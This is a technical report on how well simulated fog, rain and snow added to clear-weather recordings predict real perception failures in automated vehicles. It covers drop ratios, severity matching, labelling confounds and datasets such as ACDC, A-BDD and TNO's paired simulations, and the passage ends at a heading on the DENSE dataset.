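# Whether synthetic fog, rain and snow predict real perception failures in bad weather

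## How weather causes perception failures, and why testers simulate it

Synthetic weather testing estimates how much fog, rain or snow will degrade an automated vehicle's perception, without waiting for bad weather. Perception here means the software that turns the raw output of cameras and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) into a list or map of what is around the car. In the most common form of the test, a developer adds simulated fog, rain or snow to recordings made in clear weather, runs the software again and measures how much worse it performs. The method is cheap, but its value depends on whether the measured drop in performance matches the drop on real roads in real weather.

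Losses of this kind have preceded real crashes. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, struck and killed a pedestrian after entering an area of reduced visibility. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into that crash and three others. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what had reduced visibility. It does not specify which condition was present in each crash, so it does not show whether fog was involved in the pedestrian's death.

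By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect the conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Tesla concluded that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA has added six recent incidents to it.

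The inquiry was still under way on 20 October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In July, NHTSA had sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which includes a question about the greatest distance at which FSD detects an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility range for each figure. That answer was due on 12 August; NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight other questions to 23 September. The alleged defect is, strictly, the missing warning, but the warning matters only because FSD's perception can miss a whole vehicle, and the question about distances addresses that directly.

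### What perception models output, and how testers score them

An object detector takes a camera image or lidar scan and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare these boxes with ones drawn by human annotators. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box typically counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches some threshold, often 0.5. A missed detection is a labelled object with no matching box, and a false detection is a box with no matching object. Both can be dangerous, because a car may hit an object its detector missed or brake hard for one that doesn't exist.

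How many of each a detector produces depends on the minimum confidence a box needs before the vehicle acts on it. Average precision (AP) avoids fixing that threshold. If a detector returns three boxes for a test image with two cars, testers sort the boxes from most to least confident and work down the list. At each step they compute precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled cars found so far.

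| Confidence of box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. The detector's precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 2/3 over the second half, so its AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP).

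If fog hides the second car, the last box disappears and AP falls to 0.5. If the fog also lowers the detector's confidence in the first car from 0.9 to 0.7, that correct box ranks behind the false one and AP falls to 0.25, although the detector has still missed only the second car. The size of a drop in AP therefore doesn't show how many objects the detector missed, and two kinds of weather can cause the same drop in different ways.

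A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, or to every point of a lidar scan, instead of drawing boxes around objects. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017), an early and much-used work on synthetic fog, had models choose among 19 classes, of which eight occur as distinct objects and the rest are things like road and sky. The standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assigned to it is divided by the number that at least one of them did, and the results are averaged over the classes. For example, an image might have six road pixels and four car pixels. If a model in fog labels three of the car pixels as road and gets the rest right, road scores 6/9, car scores 1/4, and mIoU is about 0.46, even though seven of the ten pixels are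 correct. Small and rare classes count as much as large ones, which suits safety work because a pedestrian covers far fewer pixels than the road does.

### What particles in the air do to light

A camera gathers light that the sun, the sky or lamps have cast on the scene. Each pixel adds up the light arriving from one direction during the exposure but records no distance. A lidar supplies its own light, firing short infrared laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo from 100 metres away takes about two thirds of a microsecond to come back. Thousands of these measurements make a point cloud, a set of positions in space, each usually recorded with the strength of its echo.

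Water droplets interfere with both sensors in two ways. They scatter light out of its path, so that less of it arrives, and they scatter other light into the path, so that the sensor receives light that never touched the object. The attenuation coefficient, written β, measures the loss: it is the rate per metre at which fog, rain or snow removes light from a beam. If the air is uniform, the fraction of light that survives a distance ℓ is

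t = exp(−β·ℓ)

For a camera in daylight, Sakaridis and colleagues used a standard optical model that puts the loss and the gain into one line:

I = R·t + L·(1 − t)

Here R is what the pixel would record in clear air, L is the light of the bright, foggy atmosphere, and I is what the pixel records in fog. As distance grows, t shrinks, so the pixel records less light from the object and more from the atmosphere. This added light is the camera's form of backscatter, the light that particles in the air return to the sensor. Fog also reduces contrast. The atmospheric term is the same for two surfaces at the same distance and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference between a dark car and the grey road beside it is multiplied by t.

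People do not naturally think in attenuation coefficients, so meteorologists describe fog by how far one can see. The meteorological optical range (MOR) is the distance over which fog reduces a light beam to 5% of its strength. Setting exp(−β·MOR) equal to 0.05 and solving gives

MOR = 2.996 / β

where 2.996 is the natural logarithm of 20. Fog, by definition, has an MOR below one kilometre, which means an attenuation coefficient of at least 0.002996 per metre. In thick fog with an MOR of 100 metres, the coefficient is about 0.03 per metre. A car 50 metres ahead then keeps 22% of its contrast in the camera image, and a car 100 metres ahead keeps 5%.

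A lidar does worse over the same distance because its pulse crosses the fog twice. In that same fog, the echo from a car at 50 metres returns at 5% of its clear-air strength, and the echo from a car at 100 metres at 0.25%. These figures assume that infrared laser light fades at the same rate as visible light, which is roughly true in fog. Droplets close to the lidar also send back echoes of their own, called backscatter, and when one is strong enough the lidar records a point in empty air. Some lidars keep only the strongest echo of each pulse, so the fog's echo can replace the car's.

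Rain is measured instead by rainfall intensity, the depth of water that falls in an hour, in millimetres per hour. One millimetre is one litre on every square metre. Raindrops are much larger and fewer than fog droplets, and a litre of water in droplets a hundredth of a millimetre across blocks about a hundred times as much light as the same litre in drops one millimetre across. Ordinary rain therefore dims a scene far less than fog does, and much of its harm has other causes, such as water on the lens. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only what the vehicle cannot clear, and it gives general rain as an example of something wipers may deal with. Rainfall intensity also only loosely determines the attenuation coefficient, because a drizzle of fine drops and a shower of big ones can deliver the same depth of water. The link is even looser for snow, because weather services commonly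 report the melted depth, and a flake blocks far more light than the small drop it melts into.

These effects cause a perception failure when a detector trained on clear images gives a car at a fifth of its usual contrast a confidence too low to act on, or when a pedestrian returns three lidar points instead of twenty and is missed. Physics determines how much the data degrade, but only testing can show how much degradation a given model can tolerate.

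### Why testers make their own weather

Testing perception by driving in bad weather and counting the errors is difficult. Testers cannot schedule fog, so a recording crew has to be on the road when it comes, and the fog's density may change within minutes. Fewer pedestrians and cyclists go out in fog, so the recordings contain too few of the people a detector most needs to find. Labelling is also slow and uncertain, because an annotator cannot outline a car that is barely visible. Testers cannot record the same street on a clear day with the same cars in the same places, so part of any difference between the foggy and clear scores may come from the traffic.

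Sakaridis and colleagues collected and annotated 101 images of real foggy driving scenes for testing. They also made 20,550 foggy images by adding computed fog to existing clear-weather photographs. Of these, 550 had detailed labels, which required no new annotation because the labels of the clear photographs still applied. Later road datasets such as ACDC and DENSE are much larger, but real images still take more effort to obtain than simulated ones.

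Reusing the original image's labels saves annotation work, but some of those labels mark cars that the computed fog hides completely, and a detector is penalized for missing them. In real fog, the annotator would probably not have seen or labelled those cars, so the misses would not have been counted. Other things being equal, this makes computed fog look harsher than real fog, even if every pixel is right.

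One of the three ways to make synthetic weather is to compute its effects onto real recordings, which keeps the real streets, cameras and traffic. This method requires the distance to everything in the picture, because the fraction of light that reaches the camera through fog, t, depends on distance. Ordinary photographs don't record distance, so Sakaridis and colleagues estimated it from pairs of images taken side by side, then repaired large holes and severe errors in the raw estimates. Errors in distance cause errors in the fog, so a car placed too far away gets too much haze.

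Fully rendered scenes, like those a video-game engine produces, avoid that difficulty. The software has exact values for every distance and can render the same scene in any weather. But the cars, people and light are artificial too, so a model's poor performance in rendered fog may be partly due to the rendering.

The remaining source of synthetic weather is the weather chamber, a hall or outdoor rig that produces real fog or rain from water while real sensors record it. Sakaridis and colleagues mention a small one, built to study how drivers react, that could keep fog uniform and visibility steady, which is impossible on a road. The optics in a chamber are real, but the scene is artificial, with room for only a few objects at short distances. Chamber fog also may not have the same droplet sizes as natural fog. Chambers also serve as a check on computed weather.

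### Three claims that a synthetic test can make

Sakaridis and colleagues argued that their computed images are a good substitute for real foggy ones if the estimate of t at each pixel is accurate. Their main evidence was that models trained on the computed fog did significantly better on real foggy images. This is a good reason to train on computed fog, but much weaker support for testing on it. A model can learn something useful from fog that is twice as harsh as it should be, but a tester who trusts the same fog will report twice the damage.

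When testers say that synthetic weather "works", they can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that it ranks models correctly, so the model that holds up best in synthetic fog also holds up best in real fog. A stronger claim is that it gives the right failure rate. Suppose two detectors have the same score in clear weather and lose 10 and 15 points of AP in real fog, but 20 and 30 points in synthetic fog of the same density. The synthetic test ranks them correctly but overstates the failure rate, because each detector's synthetic drop is twice its real drop (a drop ratio of 2).

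The third claim is that the test finds the same individual failures that real weather causes. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in real fog, and also misses 30 when the same 100 appear in computed fog. The miss rates are identical, but if the two sets of misses were unrelated, one would expect only about nine pedestrians to be in both. An engineer who used the computed failures to decide what to fix would then mostly be working on misses that did not occur in real fog.

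When these claims hold exactly, the stronger ones imply the weaker ones. A test that reproduced every individual failure would also get the failure rate right, and a test that got the rate right for every model would rank them correctly. But a test can rank models correctly and still get their failure rates wrong, or get the rates right and still produce different individual failures. Someone choosing between two detectors may need only the ranking. A developer deciding at what visibility a car should slow down or hand back control needs the rate, as does a regulator who asks how far away a system can detect an object in fog.

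## Matching severity and comparing the losses fairly

Checking any of these claims means comparing two losses. The real drop is the score a model loses between clear weather and real bad weather. The synthetic drop is the score it loses when a tester adds computed weather to clear recordings. Both start from the model's clean score, its score before any weather, and dividing one by the other gives the drop ratio:

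drop ratio = synthetic drop / real drop

A ratio of 1 is a correct prediction. Above 1, the test shows more failure than real weather causes, and below 1 it shows less.

Take an invented detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in clear weather, 40% in real fog and 25% in synthetic fog. Its drop ratio is

(25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.5

so the synthetic fog shows only half of the real damage. Dividing 25 by 40 would give 0.63, which flatters the simulator, because the misses that need no fog at all would then count on both sides.

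The percentages are uncertain. If the 40% comes from 80 misses among 200 pedestrians, its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about ±7 points. With 200 pedestrians behind each of the three percentages, the true drop ratio could plausibly lie between about 0.25 and 0.75. These ranges assume that the misses are independent, but pedestrians in one image share the same fog, light and background. Suppose the 200 stood in 40 images, five to an image, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 within each image. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the margin would widen to about ±10 points. Consecutive video frames would widen it further because they show the same pedestrian repeatedly.

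When real weather lowers performance only slightly, the ratio of the synthetic drop to the real one is close to useless. If real drizzle lowers a detector's score by one point, a one-point error in the synthetic drop moves the ratio from 1 to 0 or 2. Reporting the two drops separately is better in such cases.

### Matching by visibility or rainfall

A ratio of 0.5 might mean only that the synthetic fog was thinner than the real fog. Severity matching rules this out by setting the two to the same strength, most directly with a physical measure. For fog, a tester who knows the MOR of the real recording can compute the attenuation coefficient (2.996 / MOR) and enter it in the simulator. Any error in the MOR makes the simulated fog too thick or too thin. A car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast at an MOR of 100 metres but 37% at 150 metres, so if the visibility meter sits in a thicker patch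 of fog than the car, the simulator will look too harsh.

Rainfall intensity is a poorer guide, even when the rain is artificial. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA, an outdoor rain rig in Germany, and PAVIN, a fog and rain platform in France.

| Facility | Rainfall the operators set (mm/h) | Average rainfall measured (mm/h) |
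|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10, 25, 50 | 8.7, 17.4, 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17, 50, 101, 175 | 19, 39, 83, 139 |

A sensor that passed a "50 mm/h" test at CARISSMA had therefore faced about 31 mm/h. Measuring the rainfall rate corrects this error but does not ensure that the drops are the right size. In one lidar experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of points on the target fell as nominal rainfall increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, the heaviest setting. The experimenters attributed the recovery to different nozzles, which had changed the size and spread of the drops.

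Xia and colleagues propose matching the drops as well. They measured an artificial rain field at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, recording at each point how many drops fell in each combination of size and speed. They then compared each of these patterns with the average pattern in real rain of similar intensity, drawing on about 10,000 real samples. Each point received a realism score, which is lower if the artificial rain contains combinations that real rain lacks. For a path through the rain field, the equivalent rainfall is a weighted average,

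R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ its realism score. Points with unnatural drops count for less. The result carries an uncertainty band, which widens if rainfall varies along the path, if the drops are unrealistic, or if a lidar's response (the number of points on a target and their mean reflectivity) falls outside the range seen in real rain.

The two paths they prefer had rain rates of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h, so the amount of water was steady along each path. But the realism scores were only 0.43 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, so the drops were still some way from those of natural rain. For this report, I find the stage where the lidar enters the most useful part of the method.

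 It can widen the band but never shifts the rainfall estimate, so the matching stays independent of the sensor under test.

### Matching by image statistics

Many road recordings lack measurements of visibility or rainfall. For these recordings, a tester can adjust the synthetic data until it matches the real data approximately on statistics such as image contrast, image brightness or the number of lidar points per object.

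*A-BDD* (2024) takes a more elaborate approach. Its makers added computed fog, rain, overcast skies and sun glare to 1,820 daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They produced 35 versions of the images, at five strengths for each effect, and chose the strengths by eye. They then measured how far each version was from real bad-weather images, using two distances. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) runs both sets of images through a neural network trained on everyday photographs and compares the features it computes:

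FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The other distance, CMMD, uses a different network, needs fewer images and does not assume that the features are normally distributed.

The FID between real BDD100K rain images and clear images was 73.6. The best synthetic rain, which included wet streets and drops on the lens, lowered this to 62.0, close to the 60.5 for real rain compared with real rain. But unaltered photographs of overcast days already scored 64.9, so a grey sky accounts for most of the improvement, and it does little to hide pedestrians.

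The distances also depend on things other than weather. The 35 versions had an average FID of 74.3 from rain images in BDD100K and 129.3 from those in *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The synthetic weather was identical in both comparisons, but the real images showed different streets and came from a different camera. A tester who made the synthetic rain heavier to reduce the distance to ACDC could be compensating for those differences instead of matching the severity of the real rain.

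*A-BDD* also checks its synthetic images with a classifier trained on real images to identify the weather. The classifier labelled more than 91% of the stronger synthetic fog images as fog. In the weakest mixed-rain version, it labelled 46% of images as fog and about 10% as rain, although CMMD put that version slightly nearer to rain. *A-BDD* therefore introduces "contrastive" versions of CMMD and FID, which reward an image set for being close to one kind of weather and far from the others. The contrastive CMMD correlated strongly with the classifier's labels for rain (0.90), while the contrastive FID did not correlate (0.02). Two reasonable measures of similarity can thus disagree sharply, and a classifier that recognises fog does not estimate its density.

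Making a synthetic image closer to the real one pixel by pixel does not guarantee more similar detections either. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, prove that a detector must give similar outputs for a real and a synthetic image if the difference between them is smaller than the change the detector can tolerate. Neural networks sometimes tolerate very little change, so the guarantee may apply to almost no image pairs. *FogDrive* (2026) reports that in the related task of removing fog from images, two standard measures of pixel similarity, PSNR and SSIM, did not track how well the detector performed. An older method that exaggerates contrast produced images far from the clear originals but rich in the outlines a detector uses. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) likewise argues that visual similarity does not show whether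 the system under test relies on the same evidence in both images.

### Tuning the simulator until the errors agree

The remaining option is to match the failures. If a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in real fog, the tester thickens the synthetic fog until the detector misses 40% there too. The drop ratio is then 1 because the tester set it to 1, so reporting it as evidence would be circular. Almost any simulator with a strength setting can reach one chosen number, even a simulator that paints grey rectangles over the image.

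A tester can learn whether a tuned simulator predicts real losses by freezing its settings and trying it on a different detector, different streets or a different density of fog. Suppose tuning on detector A gives a ratio of 1, and detector B then loses 20 points in real fog and 35 in the tuned synthetic fog. The tuning did not set B's ratio of 1.75, which suggests that the tuning captured a peculiarity of A.

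Cheng and colleagues encountered this problem in clear weather. They paired 90 real street images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, with synthetic counterparts, then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images to make each detector's errors match its errors on the real ones. For images derived from the CARLA driving simulator, the best contrast setting was 1.2 for one detector and 0.8 for another, the two ends of the range they searched. For the first detector, disagreements fell from 123 at the worst setting to 105 at the best, so most remained after tuning. These results come from the same 90 images used for tuning, and they leave testing on separate data to future work.

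### Confounds, and a design that removes some of them

Even with severity matched, a foggy recording usually differs from a clear one in other ways that affect detection, such as place, traffic, season and light. A country road, for example, may have fewer hidden pedestrians than a city street. If the invented detector above would have missed only 5% of pedestrians on the foggy route in clear weather, its real drop was 35 points instead of 30, and the drop ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.43 without any change to the simulator.

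*A-BDD* reports that a segmentation model scored 61.4% mIoU on ordinary BDD100K images and 50.7% on rain images from ACDC. Some of that loss is due to rain, but the move from America to Switzerland and the change of camera must account for some too. Comparing the whole loss with the loss from adding synthetic rain to BDD100K images would make the synthetic rain look too mild.

Reflections from a wet road are harder to handle, because they may be part of what the tester wants to measure. If a simulator is meant to reproduce rain, their effect should count toward the performance loss on real images. If it draws only falling streaks, the reflections are a confound, and a fair test should compare real images taken in rain with clear-weather images in which the road is about equally wet.

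Labels can distort the drop ratio even if the synthetic fog is perfect. For example, a detector might find all 100 cars in clear weather but miss 40 in fog, 20 that the fog completely hides and 20 that are still visible. With labels inherited from the clear image, its miss rate is 40%. An annotator looking only at the foggy image labels the 80 visible cars, and the detector misses 20 of them, or 25%. The drop ratio is 1.6, although the fog is the same in both tests. To avoid this, the tester must apply one labelling rule to both sets, for instance by leaving out every object that no person could see.

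Clear reference images of the same places, such as those in ACDC, remove differences in location from the comparison. The cleanest design also adds the synthetic weather to those references. For fog, the tester scores three images of each place: the clear one, the same image with computed fog, and one taken in real fog. The first two have identical objects, light and camera, so any drop in score between them comes only from the computed fog. The drop from the clear image to the real fog image also includes the effects of changes in traffic and sunlight. Scoring only fixed things such as road, buildings and signs would reduce the effect of traffic.

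No published study appears to have carried out this design in full. S2R-Bench has the three kinds of data required, since Xia and colleagues describe it as comparing normal data with real and simulated sensor faults. ACDC's reference images have no human-made labels, which *A-BDD* identifies as an obstacle. *BTSeg* (2023) uses another model to label them, which is tolerable for training but would add that model's mistakes to a test. The GPS matching is also only approximate. *WeatherProof* (2024) calls the pairs too inconsistent for paired training, and filtering in *BTSeg* left 277 of 400 fog pairs. The camera's position is another confound. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted it in front of the windscreen in clear weather but behind the glass in fog, rain and snow, so the drop measured on real images includes any effect of the glass.

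### What pairing revealed in the TNO study

Pairing real and simulated images is easier in clear weather, where it can show how much error comes from the rendering alone. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues did this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They ran a small and a large version of the detector YOLOv8 on five KITTI driving videos and their rendered copies from Virtual KITTI 2. They calculated AP by averaging precision over cars, trucks and buses, and counted loosely placed boxes as correct (an IoU of 0.25), so their scores are not comparable with AP elsewhere. The table shows results for the large version, with miss rates calculated from their counts.

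| Scene | AP, real | AP, simulated | Missed, real | Missed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 | 12% | 32% |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
| Busy junction, mostly stationary camera | 0.63 | 0.66 | 21% | 20% |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 8% | 6% |
| Motorway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 21% | 33% |

The simulation came close in three scenes. The large gap in the crowded scene comes partly from the labels. The software labelled 5,327 vehicles in the simulated version, compared with 2,898 in the real video, and many of the vehicles counted as missed were so well hidden that a person could hardly see them. On the forest road, both versions had 1,413 labels, but the detector produced 1,022 false detections in the real video and 267 in the copy. Fokkinga and colleagues found that many real objects had never been copied into the virtual scene.

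When they treated the real and simulated frames as separate samples, they found significant AP differences in two scenes for the large detector and three for the small one. When they compared each real frame with its simulated copy, they found significant differences in four scenes for each detector. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard frames, so the test can detect smaller differences. For the large detector, the paired difference was significant even on the urban road, where both averages round to 0.50. A tester judging a simulator therefore needs to know the size of the difference as well as whether it is significant.

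Fokkinga and colleagues also filmed a junction in Eindhoven in dry and rainy weather, by day and at night, and built a simulation of it. They matched the rain by eye, adjusting the simulated road surface until its reflections resembled those in the video.

| Condition | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
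| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

At night, real rain lowered the small detector's score by 0.11, while simulated rain raised it by 0.02. The drop ratio is about −0.2, and it is about the same for the large detector. Yet going from a dry day to a rainy night lowered the small detector's score by 0.14 in reality and 0.17 in simulation, a ratio of 1.2. That ratio looks reasonable only because the simulated darkness was much too harmful, which offset the lack of harm from the simulated rain. A tester should therefore change one condition at a time. The real scores come from only 60 frames per condition from one fixed camera, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but the missing effect of simulated rain in both detectors is harder to dismiss.

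### Agreement between individual failures

Checking whether a simulator makes a detector miss the same objects as real weather does requires tracking each object through the real and simulated versions of a scene. In the previous section's example, the detector missed 30 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and 30 in computed fog. If 21 pedestrians were missed in both, the synthetic test predicted 70% of the real failures, and 70% of the failures it predicted were real.

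Agreement on successes needs more care, because most objects are easy. In this example the two tests agree on 82 pedestrians, the 21 missed in both and the 61 found in both. Unrelated tests with the same miss rates would still agree on about 58. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, gives

κ = (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.57

where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

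Cheng and colleagues count disagreements between a detector's results on real and synthetic images, ignoring small, distant objects because missing them poses no immediate danger. In one of their examples, a detector missed two of six nearby cars in the real image. In the synthetic image it found both but missed a third that it had detected in the real one. The number of misses differs by only one, but the results differ for three cars. Over their 90 image pairs, even the best settings left at least 105 disagreements, more than one per pair.

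Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a detector's output may differ between two nearly identical real images. A fair benchmark for the simulator is how well the detector's outputs agree between two real recordings of the same objects in the same fog. Moving traffic makes such recordings almost impossible on a road, but they are feasible with parked cars, dummies in a weather chamber, or fixed objects such as signs.

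### Why better training results are weak evidence

Sakaridis and colleagues justified their synthetic fog by its value in training. *A-BDD* proposes a safety argument based on such training gains, visual appearance and similarity from the algorithm's point of view. Further training on images with synthetic rain streaks raised the segmentation model's score on ACDC rain from 50.7% to 52.1%.

The same experiment shows that this proves little about prediction. Training on computed fog raised the rain score to 51.3%, but training on computed sun glare, which does not realistically simulate rain, raised it almost as much, to 51.1%. Varied or degraded images can make a model more robust in general, whether or not they resemble the weather in the test. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the experimenters picked the best of 30 rounds of training using the same ACDC rain images on which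 they reported the score.

Versions whose features lay closer to ACDC rain tended to produce larger gains, so the gains do carry some information about resemblance, but very little about strength. *FogDrive* attributes the benefit of training in fog to the detector learning to use the faint evidence that remains, which it could also learn from fog of the wrong density.

A training result can also reveal a difference between synthetic and real fog that a test score would hide. In *From Filters to VLMs* (2025), a fog-removal model trained on synthetic fog lowered a detector's score in ACDC's real fog from 37.3% mAP on the untouched images to 35.6%. This is good evidence that the synthetic and real fog differed in a way that mattered to this model, but it does not show whether synthetic fog would over- or under-predict a detector's losses. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object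 Detection* (2026) separates synthetic fog's usefulness in training from its realism, which it measures by asking people. Its 22 non-expert participants preferred the new fog to an older version in 93% of 440 comparisons, but this preference does not show how well either version predicts a detector's failure rate.

### The first-failure measure and its missing unit

Instead of measuring the loss at one severity, a tester can look for the severity at which a detector first fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, do this by adding synthetic weather to an image in steps of 2.5%, from 0 to 100% strength. The first-failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the detector's output differs from its output on the clear image:

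FFC(x, M) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) ≠ M(x) }

Here x is the image, M is the detector, and φ(x, i) is the image with weather of strength i. Small shifts in a box's position do not count as a difference. The comparison is with the detector's own clear-weather output, so a car it misses in clear weather never counts against it. Averages over 100 images, with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows.

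| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.37 (0.18) |
| YOLOv11s | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.15 (0.18) |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.19 (0.23) |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.21) | 0.13 (0.20) |

Pettersen and Zhu infer from the first row that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous to rely on above "70% fog thickness". That limit is too high to be safe, because 0.70 is an average and the detector had already failed on many images at lower strengths. They acknowledge that a limit may need to account for the standard deviation.

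The larger difficulty is that a setting of 70% can't be converted to a visibility without knowing what full strength represents. Suppose the attenuation coefficient rises in proportion to the strength setting. If full strength corresponds to an MOR of 50 metres, a setting of 70% corresponds to 71 metres. If full strength corresponds to 100 metres, the same setting corresponds to 143 metres. The detector and its coefficient are the same in both cases, but the visibility at which the car should stop relying on the detector is twice as high in the second. Any proportional error in the severity scale carries over to that limit. Such an error wouldn't change the detectors' ranking, but a scale that is stretched in some parts and compressed in others could reorder their averages.

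The rain and snow scales seem to be uneven. All four detectors lost confidence abruptly at about 40% and 60% rain, and between 0 and 2.5% snow, then gradually recovered it. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these drops to the weather software because they affected every detector at once. Three of the four average rain coefficients are close to 0.40, where one of the drops occurs, but the coefficients vary widely between images, so this may be a coincidence. In snow, a first failure at very low strength may mostly reflect the software switching the effect on.

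## Real-weather datasets and weather chambers as the yardstick

The drop ratio has the real drop in its denominator, so testers who mismeasure the real drop will also misjudge the simulator. If real fog lowers a detector's score by 30 points but a flawed recording shows a loss of only 20, a perfect simulator gets a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1. Testers measure the real drop on road recordings or in weather chambers. Road recordings contain natural weather, but often nobody measured how thick the fog was or how hard it rained. Chambers have instruments for that, but their fog and rain come from nozzles, and the scene is a hall with a few parked objects.

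### ACDC and its clear reference images

ACDC contains 8,012 images of Swiss roads. Half of them show fog, rain, snow or night, with about 1,000 images of each, and the other half show the same places in normal conditions. ACDC is small for a driving dataset but large for a bad-weather one. When Sakaridis and colleagues looked through the 10,000 BDD100K images that have segmentation labels, they found only 1,346 with any of the four conditions.

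In thick fog a person often cannot tell where the road ends and the pavement begins, and a test set without such regions covers only the easy parts of the picture. ACDC's annotators therefore first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used a clear-weather image of the same place to fill in regions they had left blank. A mask records which pixels were uncertain.

This makes ACDC's labels similar to those of computed fog, which also come from a clear view. The previous section described a labelling bias in which inherited labels make computed fog look too harsh. Much of that bias should disappear for roads, buildings and signs when computed fog is compared with ACDC. It remains for traffic, because a car that the fog hid completely does not appear in a clear image taken at another time.

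The uncertain regions affect the scores considerably. Sakaridis and colleagues used a version of mIoU that lets a model attach a confidence to each pixel and rewards low confidence where the annotators were uncertain. They supplied the annotators' mask as the confidence, which shows the most a model could gain by knowing where the image is unreadable. The score of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation model, rose from 68.7% to 73.1% in fog, but only from 73.5% to 75.0% in rain. A tester who leaves these regions out of the real images but keeps them in the synthetic ones would therefore distort the comparison more for fog.

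ACDC includes labels for 1,503 of the clear images, so the lack of labels is now less of an obstacle. For these places, a tester can run the three-image comparison from the previous section without using labels from another model. The GPS matching is still inexact, and the camera position still changes between images.

The more serious gap is that Sakaridis and colleagues describe no measurement of visibility or rainfall, although they chose recordings of intense conditions. Suppose computed fog with an MOR of 150 metres causes the same performance loss in a model as ACDC's real fog. The simulator may be accurate, or the real fog may have had an MOR of 250 metres and the simulator may be too mild. Results on ACDC can't show which is true, but they can show whether one strength of computed fog gives the right loss for several models at once.

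ACDC also shows that the drop in real bad weather depends strongly on a model's training. The segmentation model HRNet, trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German city streets in good weather, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes but 38.4% on ACDC's fog images. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on ACDC instead, it scored 74.7% on the same fog images. About 36 of the 42 lost points therefore came from things the first model had not met in training, such as fog, Swiss roads or a different camera, rather than from detail the fog had destroyed. A simulator that reproduces only the destroyed detail could badly underestimate the loss for a model trained in clear weather.

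Averaging over classes hides another difference between fog and snow. Separate copies of DeepLabv3+, each trained and tested on one condition, scored 68.7% mIoU in fog and 70.5% in snow. For people alone, the IoU was 53.5% in fog and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that people score lower in fog because it reduces contrast and distant people already appear small in the image. The foggy and snowy images show different people at different distances, though, so fog may not account for the whole 25-point gap. A simulator checked only against mIoU could still badly misestimate how well a model detects people.

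### DENSE and its fog classes

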